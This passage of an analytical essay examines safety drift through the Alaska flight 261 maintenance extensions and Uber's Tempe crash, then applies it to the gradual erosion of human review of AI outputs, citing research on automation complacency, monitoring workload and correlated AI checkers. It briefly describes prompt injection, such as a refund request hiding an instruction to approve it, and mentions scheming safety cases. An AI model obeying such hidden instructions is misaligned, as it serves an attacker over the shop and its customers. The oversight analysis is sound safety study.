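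But the proof does not establish whether a given hospital or shipping company meets its assumptions. Helferich (2016), in slides on a simulation of the drift from safe to unsafe states, calls system dynamics models "illustrative, not predictive" and lists validation and better expert estimates as future work. Nizar and colleagues likewise aimed to predict patterns of behaviour rather than particular values, and tested only the model's construction and its behaviour in extreme scenarios. Reproducing the intended pattern is a fairly weak test of a model, since its builders would have revised it if it had failed.

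Several different mechanisms can also produce the same pattern. A catch rate that falls from 90 to 85 per cent in a year could result from steady budget pressure, a norm that slips each time a dip causes no harm, or busy weeks that wear down the standard. The models imply different responses. Easing the budget pressure would stop the first decline, but it would not restore a norm that has already slipped, and a few busy weeks each winter could still wear down the standard at a pharmacy with an ample annual budget.

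The timing of the losses could help to tell these mechanisms apart. If steady pressure is responsible, the catch rate should decline in quiet months as well as busy ones. If the norm slips only after a dip beyond it, only an exceptionally busy week should have a lasting effect. An asymmetric standard should slip a little in every busy spell, roughly in proportion to the spell's length. A pharmacy could look for these differences by planting wrong doses throughout the year, but with random variation as large as in the first example, a confident answer would require results from several years or several pharmacies.

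## Two cases of reduced checking and the limits of accident histories

Accident investigators sometimes have the dated records that modellers lack. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has described in detail how two organisations reduced their checks before fatal accidents. An airline lengthened its maintenance intervals over eleven years, and a company testing self-driving cars removed several safeguards much more quickly.

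### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Mexico dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. A jackscrew in the MD-83's tail moves the horizontal stabiliser, which helps control whether the nose points up or down. The screw turns inside a nut made of softer metal. The nut's threads had worn so thin that the screw stripped them out in flight, and no other part could hold the stabiliser in place. The NTSB attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. The airline had extended the intervals between lubrications and between checks for wear, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had approved both extensions. The NTSB named the extensions and their approval as contributing factors.

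Mechanics protected the nut with two routine tasks. They greased the jackscrew and, less often, did an *end play check*, measuring how far the screw could move within the nut to gauge thread wear. Airlines group such tasks into short, frequent A checks, rarer B checks, and C checks that take days. The table shows how the lubrication interval changed, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). The last column is a rough estimate of the safety margin.

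| Date | Flight hours between lubrications | What the airline changed | Justification | Lubrications it could miss in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | Starting point, every second B check | Part of the original programme, which the FAA approved | 2 |
| March 1987 | 500 | Every B check | Stricter than the manufacturer's 600 to 900 hours | 4 |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | Abolished B checks, moved the task to every eighth A check | Investigators found none | 1 |
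| February 1991 | 1,200 | A checks every 150 hours instead of 125 | Investigators found none | 1 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | A checks every 200 hours | Investigators found none | 0 |
| July 1996 | About 2,550 | Separate task, every eight months | The manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours | 0 |

The estimate is based on the condition of the airline's other aircraft. Few of them had unusual wear, so the NTSB inferred that the grease stayed effective for about 2,550 hours. If it lasted exactly that long, mechanics who greased the screw every 500 hours could miss four lubrications in a row before it ran dry, but on a 2,550-hour schedule they could not miss any. By this estimate, the margin for missed lubrications was gone by 1994, but its loss had no visible effect as long as mechanics did every lubrication properly.

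The final interval was about 3.6 times the 1985 interval, five times the 1987 interval, and at least seven times the 300 to 350 hours in the original design documents of 1964. In 1991 and 1994, the interval grew because A checks became less frequent, while the lubrication instruction still called for grease at every eighth A check.

The 1996 extension was justified on paper by the manufacturer's recommendation, which had just risen to 3,600 hours, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline accepted this as sufficient. But the review board behind the new figure had extended C checks as a package without analysing each task. The board did not consider the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. The airline and its inspector each had reason to think that somebody else had examined the jackscrew, an industry-scale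 example of Hollnagel's rule "it has been checked earlier by someone else".

### The check for wear

The airline also did end play checks less often. In 1985 it did them at every second C check, or every 5,000 flight hours. By July 1988 the interval was 26 months, then about 6,400 hours. This change needed FAA approval, but investigators found no record of what the airline had submitted to get it. In April 1996 the interval became 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, nearly twice the original.

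To justify the 1996 extension, the airline reviewed the faults that mechanics had recorded during C checks on five aircraft, out of a fleet of just over 40. The FAA approved the extension about a month later. Because of the review, the airline excluded two lubrication tasks with a history of problems and scheduled them more often. The end play check had no such history, so the airline lengthened its interval along with the rest of the package. The NTSB objected that the absence of recorded problems is generally not an adequate reason to do a critical task less often.

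About three-fifths of the increase in flight hours between checks required no decision, because it came from flying the aircraft more. The manufacturer recommended a check every 7,200 hours or 30 months, whichever came first, but Alaska was the only US airline that counted only the months. Its aircraft flew about 318 hours a month in 1996, up from 246 in 1988, so an interval kept at 26 months would still have grown from 6,400 to about 8,300 hours.

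In September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured end play of 0.040 inches (about 1 mm), exactly the permitted maximum, on the aircraft that later crashed. They planned to replace the nut, which the airline did not keep in stock. Three days later, a lead mechanic on another shift cancelled the plan because the reading was within limits, and ordered a recheck. The recheck gave 0.033 inches five times, and the aircraft returned to service. The inspector later said he had considered the first reading at the very edge, especially with another two years until the next check. The limit had stayed at 0.040 inches for decades, but it gave less protection as the interval between checks grew.

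The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. Under the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, it would have taken place at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

The last lubrication was in September 1999. The mechanic responsible said the job took about an hour, whereas Boeing, which by then owned the manufacturer, estimated 4.5 person-hours. Investigators found no effective grease on the working part of the screw. According to the FAA's accident page, *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had missed or inadequately performed this lubrication and probably earlier ones.

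### Approved steps and an unapproved total

The hurried lubrication and the effect of busier aircraft fit the usual description of drift, but the extensions were explicit decisions. The airline wrote them into its maintenance programme. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports the board as saying that the FAA repeatedly allowed them without good reason.

But the record contains no decision to lubricate the jackscrew a fifth as often as in 1987. Under the procedures, each new interval was compared with the current one. For example, the airline could lengthen a periodic check by up to 10 per cent of its current interval without asking the FAA. Seventeen such extensions would turn a 500-hour interval into one of more than 2,500 hours, and each would comply with the rule.

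The saving on this task was small. At the fleet's 1996 rate of use, extending the interval from 500 to 2,550 hours saved about 28 person-hours a year per aircraft. Across the 34 aircraft the airline had in 2000, that is roughly half of one mechanic's working year. Presumably most of the benefit came from doing fewer A and C checks, and the jackscrew lost protection as a by-product. That would be consistent with Rasmussen's cost gradient, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention cost pressure.

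Sidney Dekker made flight 261 a central example of what he calls *drift into failure*. Dekker (2011) uses it as a case study in complexity, where small contributions can have large effects. According to the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's summary of his view, drift can happen without broken rules or unusual pressure. People make small choices that are reasonable given what they know, but nobody sees the whole system. The safety boundary keeps moving, and its location is essentially unknowable until the crash.

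This describes the approvals well, except that the steps were not very small. The 1988 approval doubled the lubrication interval, and later ones added 20, 33 and 59 per cent. The claim that the boundary was unknowable is also too strong. The designers had specified how often to grease the screw, and the manufacturer had warned airlines in 1984 and 1991 to keep to 600 hours. Nobody knew exactly where the boundary lay. The designers had not considered that the part could fail through complete wear of the threads, and the NTSB later judged even the 7,200-hour limit between end play checks too long. But by comparing its intervals with the old ones, the airline could have seen that it was moving toward the boundary.

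### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made recording simpler. Uber said this allowed it to use more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's competitor Cruise used two people. Uber's single operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to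 notice a lapse.

Uber could check on operators through a camera facing into the car, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a violation. The company could not document how often they watched it. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

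Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands. When Uber's system detected a danger that required hard braking, it waited one second to avoid braking violently at false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard even to make the impact less severe.

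Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change. It could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for such crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent and began its one-second wait.

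The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Volvo simulated the collision with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its own braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

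### Drift and decision at Uber

Tempe is a weaker example of drift than flight 261. Uber removed the second operator, disabled Volvo's systems and delayed emergency braking for stated reasons, and these changes took effect immediately. Supervision was weak, but the record does not show that it had declined. The operators' phone use looks more like drift, since people can easily stop watching a system that rarely fails, but 18 detected violations do not show a trend without a count of undetected ones.

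In both cases, nobody made a decision about the changes as a whole. Uber's braking delay and its removal of Volvo's protection both relied on the operator to step in. The company then removed one of the two people in the car and rarely checked on the other. An engineer who worked on the radar conflict could reasonably have counted on two people watching the road. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety, so nobody was specifically responsible for considering the changes together.

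Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with most of these layers restored. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded an alarm when the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber removed the braking delay and changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which shows that the technical conflict could be solved. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

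Uber had reduced its safety margin to test faster, and it then slowed its testing considerably to restore that margin. When the NTSB published its report, the company was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. This resembles the inward jump of the marginal boundary that Cook and Rasmussen described.

### The organisations that did not have accidents

Both histories come from organisations where somebody died, so they are poor evidence of how dangerous reduced checking is in general. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations reduce an important check during a decade, and ten of the 1,000 have a serious accident. If the reductions make no difference, about eight of the ten accidents will happen at organisations that reduced the check. If the reductions more than double the risk, about nine will. Either way, an investigator who studies only the ten accidents will find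 that most happened where the check had been reduced. To tell which is true, the investigator would also have to examine the 990 organisations that had no accident.

The same problem affects attempts to apply such histories to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI developers from disasters including Bhopal, Challenger and the Therac-25 radiation machine. They list preconditions such as permanent rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news", and write that these are common in the information technology sector. If so, their presence cannot show which companies are heading for disaster. Correcting them may still be worthwhile, but the histories do not show how much that would reduce the risk.

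After the crash of flight 261, airlines inspected the jackscrews on similar aircraft, which allows a partial comparison. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that Alaska had the most aircraft with problems, six out of 34. But US Airways, which also lubricated its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, had no reportable problems on any of its 62 aircraft. The NTSB eventually identified only two Alaska jackscrews, besides the one that failed, that had worn unusually fast, which is too few to establish that the airlines differed. Still, the inspections show that a long interval does not wear out a jackscrew by itself. A long interval removes the protection against a missed lubrication, and an airline may not discover this if its mechanics never miss one.

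### What hindsight adds

Knowing the outcome also affects which events an investigator includes in the story. In 1997, Alaska Airlines began using a different grease on its jackscrews. The manufacturer had not finished testing it, the internal form lacked required signatures, and the airline collected no specific data on how well it worked. After a crash caused by poor lubrication, the NTSB had the grease tested and ruled it out as a factor in the wear. Without those tests, the change of grease would look in hindsight like a step toward the crash, and it would fit the story of drift as well as the longer intervals do.

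An accident history also depends on where it starts. The NTSB reported that the lubrication interval grew by more than 400 per cent, which is correct counting from 1987, when the interval was shortest. Counting from 1985, the increase was about 260 per cent. A history that begins in 1987 omits the shortening of the interval after 1985, which was the only change that made the jackscrew safer.

*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) raises the related objection that explanations by drift assume a predefined optimal way of working from which people depart. For the jackscrew, the norm could be the designers' lubrication interval of 300 to 350 hours, the later 600 to 900 hours, or the 3,600 hours that the manufacturer recommended at the time of the crash. By that last standard, Alaska Airlines was lubricating its jackscrews more often than necessary. It is easy to prefer the older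 figures after the crash, but an FAA inspector in 1996 had the manufacturer's latest recommendation available to him.

Dekker's defenders have good answers to some of these criticisms. He does not claim that people behaved irrationally, and investigators who take his approach try to reconstruct what people saw at the time, partly to avoid hindsight. A single case can also show how a mechanism works, though not how common it is. Flight 261 showed that an airline can extend the interval for a critical maintenance task without anyone examining that task. The NTSB then recommended that the FAA review all maintenance intervals for critical parts and identify those that airlines or manufacturers had extended without adequate engineering support. Such a review would include extensions that had not led to an accident.

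In November 1999, eleven weeks before the crash, an FAA supervisor in Seattle asked for more inspectors and warned that, without them, the risk of accidents at Alaska Airlines was "heightened". A new oversight system had left inspectors with much less time for surveillance. Hindsight could not have influenced this warning, but selection still matters, because a similar warning about an airline that never crashed would have attracted little attention.

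Drift is hard to find before an accident. Grotan (2011), in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience*, cites the safety researcher Jean-Christophe Le Coze's observation that people who study normal operations are looking for something much less clear before an accident than after one. Grotan adds that the clues are fuzzier beforehand and may be missing altogether.

### Telling drift from useful adaptation

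Organisations that stay safe also change how they work. *Drift, adaptation, resilience and reliability* (Kenneth Pettersen and Paul Schulman, 2019) calls for a clearer, empirical way to separate drift from useful adaptation. If researchers call a change drift when an accident follows and adaptation when none does, the label gives no information beyond whether an accident happened.

One possible way to tell drift from adaptation without relying on the outcome is to ask whether people knew what a check protected against when they reduced it, and whether they then looked for the effects. By this criterion, Alaska's 1996 review was adaptation for the two tasks it examined and excluded, and drift for the end play check, which it never considered separately. Uber had grounds to think that the tablet made recording easier, but it did little to find out whether one person could keep watching the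 road. Someone could have made these judgements in 1996 or 2017, before either accident. However, the criterion only identifies careless changes, some of which are harmless.

Research on *high-reliability organisations* describes adaptation that did not end in disaster. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that did hazardous work with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Carrier crews worked under great pressure, had high turnover and constantly adjusted their procedures, but even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. At Alaska Airlines in 1997, by contrast, the inspector's concern about a reading at the limit led to a recheck, and the aircraft left with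 the same nut.

These studies count against the idea that pressure and local adaptation must eventually use up the safety margin. But they have their own selection problem, because the researchers chose organisations for their success. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still had accidents. A navy also doesn't compete on price, so its carriers provide little evidence about whether such habits survive commercial pressure.

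### Airline safety under competition

Airlines do face that pressure. The United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, many other countries followed, and price competition has been intense for most of the time since. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell to about a fortieth of its earlier level, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. If competition had steadily pushed airlines toward the safety boundary and nothing had counteracted it, the risk should have risen.

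Rasmussen's model allows the boundary to move. More reliable engines, better navigation and automatic terrain warnings have made many old mistakes survivable, so an airline can save money and still be further from an accident than before. Rasmussen doubted that such gains would last, but people in aviation have used up at most part of the added margin.

The defenders can also point to an unusually strong counter-gradient. After flight 261, the FAA required every US airline with this type of jackscrew to lubricate it every 650 flight hours and check its end play every 2,000. One airline's accident thus restored the margin at all of them, including those whose own records gave them no reason to change. Aviation needs this kind of learning. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that even the most exhaustive tests cannot capture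 every subtlety of how a jetliner will perform over billions of hours. Few other industries combine near-identical equipment, public investigations and a regulator that can order a fleet-wide change within weeks.

An industry's average safety record can also improve while one company loses safety margin. The worldwide risk of flying fell throughout the years when Alaska Airlines extended its maintenance intervals, and an accident rate covering thousands of aircraft could not have shown the condition of one airline's jackscrews.

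These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the model's main prediction, that migration toward the boundary is very likely. Commercial aviation as a whole has moved away from the boundary for half a century. If safety can improve or decline under competition, depending on the strength of the counter-pressures, then the model can predict a direction only after someone has measured both the pressures and the counter-pressures. The model is more convincing for a particular check that nobody is defending, such as the jackscrew tasks between 1988 and 1996. The NTSB evidently thought this drift could happen again, since it warned in its report that nothing guaranteed the new, shorter intervals would stay short.

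## How the two accounts describe reduced human review of AI outputs

Checks on an AI system's work can shrink as the jackscrew checks did, through steps that nobody adds up. An invented case shows how Rasmussen's and Hollnagel's accounts would describe this. An online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. An AI system drafts a decision on each, and two employees compare the draft with the order record and the shop's refund policy before it goes to the customer. They spend four minutes on each draft. The AI gets 50 drafts a week wrong, half by refusing money the shop owes and half by granting money it doesn't owe. The employees catch 90 per cent of the wrong drafts. A complaints desk and a yearly audit by the finance department serve as later checks.

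### From every draft to a monthly summary

The reviewers are the first to reduce the review. They also answer the phones, and after some months of mostly correct AI drafts they begin to skim, spending a minute on each. This frees 50 hours a week for calls. They can justify skimming with Hollnagel's rule "it looks fine", but wrong refusals also look fine because they are as well written as right ones. Corrections fall from 45 a week to 20, so the team leader concludes that the AI has improved. The complaints desk now has to deal with most of the wrong refusals.

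Before Christmas the team leader needs more people on the phones. Reviewers change only 2 per cent of drafts, so the rule "it is normally OK, there is no need to check" seems to apply, and the team leader tells them to read one draft in five. That saves another 13 hours. The reviewers keep skimming because a minute per draft has become normal. They still correct 2 per cent of what they read, so nothing appears to have changed. Customers who are wrongly refused may complain, but those who receive too much rarely do, so the yearly audit is the main defence against overpayment.

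In spring the operations manager switches on a feature that flags the AI's low-confidence drafts, and reviewers read only those, about 50 a week. The justification is "it has been checked earlier by someone else", but the earlier check is done by software. Reviewers save no time, because they read the doubtful cases properly, but 95 per cent of customers now get an immediate answer. Reviewers correct 9 of the 50 flagged drafts, which suggests the flags work. Nobody reads the other 950, of which 40 are wrong, so catching errors depends heavily on the flagging rule.

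When a reviewer leaves, the head of department saves a salary by not replacing her and relies on a monthly summary of refunds, complaints and response times. This is negative reporting, in which a lack of reported problems counts as good news. The complaints desk and the audit are then the only remaining checks on the AI's outputs.

| Form of review | Reviewers' hours per week | Wrong drafts corrected | Wrong decisions that reach customers |
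|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft, read carefully | 67 | 45 | 5 |
| Every draft, skimmed | 17 | 20 | 30 |
| One in five, skimmed | 3 | 4 | 46 |
| Flagged drafts, read carefully | 3 | 9 | 41 |
| Monthly summary | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Rasmussen's effort gradient explains the skimming, and his cost gradient explains most of what the managers did. Ten times as many wrong decisions reached customers at the end as at the beginning, but each person compared the new arrangement only with the previous one. More than half of the loss came from skimming, the only change nobody wrote down, so an auditor who read the shop's policies would find only the three smaller changes.

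### What automation adds

Reviewers can also become less careful without saving any time, unlike the person in Hollnagel's trade-off, who gives up care to gain time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on *automation complacency*, or monitoring an automated system less well than its reliability warrants. It occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as the phones do at the refund desk. A complacent reviewer may spend the full four minutes and still catch fewer errors. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. The paper also reviews *automation bias*, in which people follow wrong advice from a system or overlook a problem because the system did not point it out.

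Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed something similar when 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a hidden defect, or visibly failed a test. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake or the system had done well before. Others noticed their inattention only afterwards, for instance when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Reduced review can therefore be partly a choice and partly drift, even in the same person.

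Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from research on automation that people who oversee AI agents lose practice in the work they are supposed to judge. At the refund desk, employees who no longer decide cases would gradually forget the exceptions in the policy. If the shop then restored four-minute reading, they might no longer catch 90 per cent of the errors.

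*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) calculates the review workload by multiplying the number of items by the time a proper review of each one takes. Review can remain thorough only while this workload fits within the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and staff time by a fixed amount, the workload will eventually exceed the time, however much spare time there was at first. Suppose the shop has 80 hours available for 67 hours of reading, and requests grow by 30 per cent a year. With no new staff, it runs out of time in about eight months. Doubling the staff would postpone this by only 2.6 years.

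Naito restricts the argument to settings where anyone can submit material. A refund desk fits, especially if customers use AI to write their claims, but a hospital that uses AI only on its own patients' scans has more control over the volume. The growth rates are also assumptions. Naito cites research on time pressure among patent examiners. After a promotion reduces their time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for reviewers who cannot keep up with AI agents, and warns that it can begin long before any failure.

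A rival that cuts review first moves the shop's economic boundary inward, as in Rasmussen's model. At £20 an hour, careful reading costs the shop £1.33 per request, while reading only the flagged drafts costs about 7p. Perhaps more importantly, the rival can pay refunds at once, so the shop's customers have a reason to leave if they must wait for a reviewer.

### Who has made the argument for AI

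Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, connected Rasmussen's model to AI through the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. One of Leveson's lessons is that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk, and that organisations can predict this and detect it during use. Dobbe applies this to AI by considering the people and institutions around an AI model as well as the model itself. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process and an adequate understanding of how it works. The head of department in the refund case can still change the policy, but cannot easily tell from a monthly total whether individual decisions are right. Dobbe supports the analogy with examples but does not measure whether organisations that use AI migrate toward higher risk.

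The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in December 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. For example, a refund request could contain a hidden instruction to approve it. Rehberger argues that companies let models act on untrusted text, see that it usually goes well, and then relax or skip human review because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

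When attacks are possible, a record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety than it was for the software company's two layers of checks. The calculation for those checks assumed that faults arrive at a steady rate. But attacks may be absent because nobody has yet found the weakness or thought it worth exploiting, and once somebody does, they can exploit it repeatedly.

Barkett and colleagues apply the argument to companies that develop AI. Alongside Challenger, they consider the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research.

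| Mechanism | Example from the earlier disasters | What Barkett and colleagues see at AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing modified an old design, which was faster and cheaper, after Airbus announced a competing aircraft | Competition makes safety tests that could delay a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely despite eroded O-rings | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model will be safe |
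| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour blocks information | Three Mile Island's operators handled anomalies informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence those who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Developers define, run and enforce their own safety evaluations |

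The comparison is plausible, but it cannot show that AI developers are drifting. Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because their records are unusually complete, and acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". When safety researchers resign or a company revises its safety policy, the company may be normalizing a danger or learning under difficult conditions. Vaughan could measure NASA's later decisions against its original standard for the O-rings, but AI developers have few mature standards, so it is often unclear what they would be drifting from.

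Developers' use of their own systems may be closer to the refund case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a company might give a model more autonomy and less oversight as the model's record of good work grows, until people no longer understand what it is doing.

### Where the fit is weaker

Reducing review does not always reduce safety. Suppose the shop buys a better AI that gets 5 drafts a week wrong instead of 50. If nobody reviews them, 5 wrong decisions reach customers, the same number as when employees carefully read every draft from the old system. The safety boundary has moved outward as far as the operating point has.

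*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a rule for when to check AI outputs. In its model, longer reading finds more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer than the one before. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, *c* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *R* is the effort of correcting it beforehand, all in minutes. At the refund desk, if *κ* is 2 minutes and *c* − *R* is 200 minutes, the threshold is 1 per cent.

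Above that threshold, the best reading time is *κ* multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold. This is 3.2 minutes per draft for an AI that gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong, and 1.4 minutes for one that gets 2 per cent wrong. In both cases, 1 per cent of all decisions are still wrong when they reach customers, so a reviewer who responds correctly to a better AI spends less time on each draft and lets through as many errors as before. But reviewers cannot see the error rate. If they believe it has fallen to 2 per cent when it is still 5, they will read each draft for 1.4 minutes, which is too short, and let through errors in 2.5 per cent of decisions.

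Lijo tested how mistaken trust affects an AI reviewer that checked business briefs with nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The experiment shows how false confidence can reduce checking, but it did not directly measure how people behave.

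Removing a check that has already become superficial does little further harm. Once the refund reviewers skim a fifth of the drafts, they catch 4 of the 50 errors each week, so abolishing the review makes the shop only slightly less safe than keeping it unchanged.

The speed of change is harder to fit into either account. People's habits usually change gradually, but a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. If a new version raises the better AI's errors from 5 a week to 30, the shop loses margin even though its employees work as before. Earlier drift still affects how soon anyone notices. Employees who carefully read 200 drafts a week would find about five errors in the first week instead of about one. The monthly summary might show nothing for weeks and might never include the overpaid customers. This is why Barkett and colleagues want separate safety evidence for each new generation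 of models.

An AI can also repeat one error across many decisions. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a dangerous heater, 300 customers ask for refunds in the same week, and the AI applies the ordinary 30-day limit and refuses them all. Several human clerks would be less likely to make the same mistake 300 times. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Dobbe discusses, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. The scandal shows how widely such errors can spread, but it doesn't show that drift caused them.

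When the AI repeats the same error, a different cut in review matters most. Someone who knows about the recall can discover the problem by reading just one of the refusals properly, so even a small random sample gives good protection. Reviewing only flagged drafts may give no protection, because the AI can be equally confident about all 300. In the table, moving from a skimmed sample to flagged drafts catches 9 scattered errors instead of 4, but it also removes the only routine chance of seeing a mistake that the AI makes confidently and often.

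A second AI may not catch the errors that a human reviewer would have caught. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that models with similar training data or a common ancestor can fail on the same cases. It proposes measuring this by taking the share of the first system's errors that the checker misses and dividing it by the share it misses among errors from an independent source. If a shop's checker misses 40 per cent of the refund AI's errors but only 10 per cent of errors planted by employees, the ratio is 4. The shop would then let through 20 of 50 wrong drafts, instead of the 5 it would expect from the planted errors. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is not fully independent either.

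Finally, some reductions in review are open decisions. If the head of department announces that nobody will read individual drafts any more, and explains why, that decision is not drift. Drift may still describe how the decision came to look harmless, because reviewers had made few corrections after months of skimming.

### Telling drift from justified delegation

Approval rates cannot distinguish the two, because reviewers should approve more drafts if the AI has improved. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that people who reviewed AI-written code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience. They consider three explanations: justified trust, workload and habit. They favour habit combined with workload, partly because they expect a reviewer with justified trust to keep inspecting as closely as before. In Lijo's model, however, a well-informed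 reviewer inspects less as errors become rarer. Yu and colleagues also concede that the rise in approvals could be rational, since they had no measure of the code's quality.

The missing measurement is the number of errors in the AI's output before and after review. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence warrants. An organisation can look in several places for evidence of this gap and of how it arose.

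| Observation | Points to drift | Points to justified delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the evidence | Nobody measured errors before the cut, or someone did so only to defend it afterwards | A measured fall in errors came before the cut |
| What the cuts follow | Busy periods, departures, budget cuts or a rival's move | New information about the AI's errors |
| Errors that get through | They increase, or nobody knows how many there are | They stay within a limit set beforehand |
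| Where review shrinks | Everywhere, or wherever people are busiest | Mainly where errors are rare or cheap to correct |
| After a new model version | Review stays at the reduced level | Review increases until the new version has its own record |
| Knowledge of other defences | Each team assumes that another one checks | Someone has tested the defences that remain |

Barkett and colleagues propose a version of the second test for AI developers' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events if they are normalizing danger. The dates are public, so researchers can run the test before any disaster. The test is only partial because a rival's release can also bring new safety information.

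No single row is decisive. A company may cut review in a busy month and turn out to be right about the AI. Another may measure errors carefully on easy cases and then apply the result to hard ones. The refund shop's skimming fails on almost every row. Its move to flagged drafts does better on the row about where review shrinks, but nobody measured how many wrong drafts the flags would miss.

The shop could have obtained that evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI's error rate is below Lijo's threshold of 1 per cent, the shop would have to check about 300 randomly chosen drafts and find no errors. Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test. If the shop checked 2,000 drafts and allowed up to 12 errors, that chance would rise to about 79 per cent at the same level of confidence. At four minutes per draft, the larger test would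 take 133 hours, as long as the shop originally spent on review every two weeks.

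## Measurements of human review of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Few organisations publish tests like the one the refund shop could run. Most published measurements come from software development, where AI agents write and run code and the tools record what people approve. People can review an agent's work before each action, if the agent asks for permission, and at the end, before the finished code is added to the project.

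### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows an *approval prompt* asking for the user's permission before most actions that could change something. Users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking.

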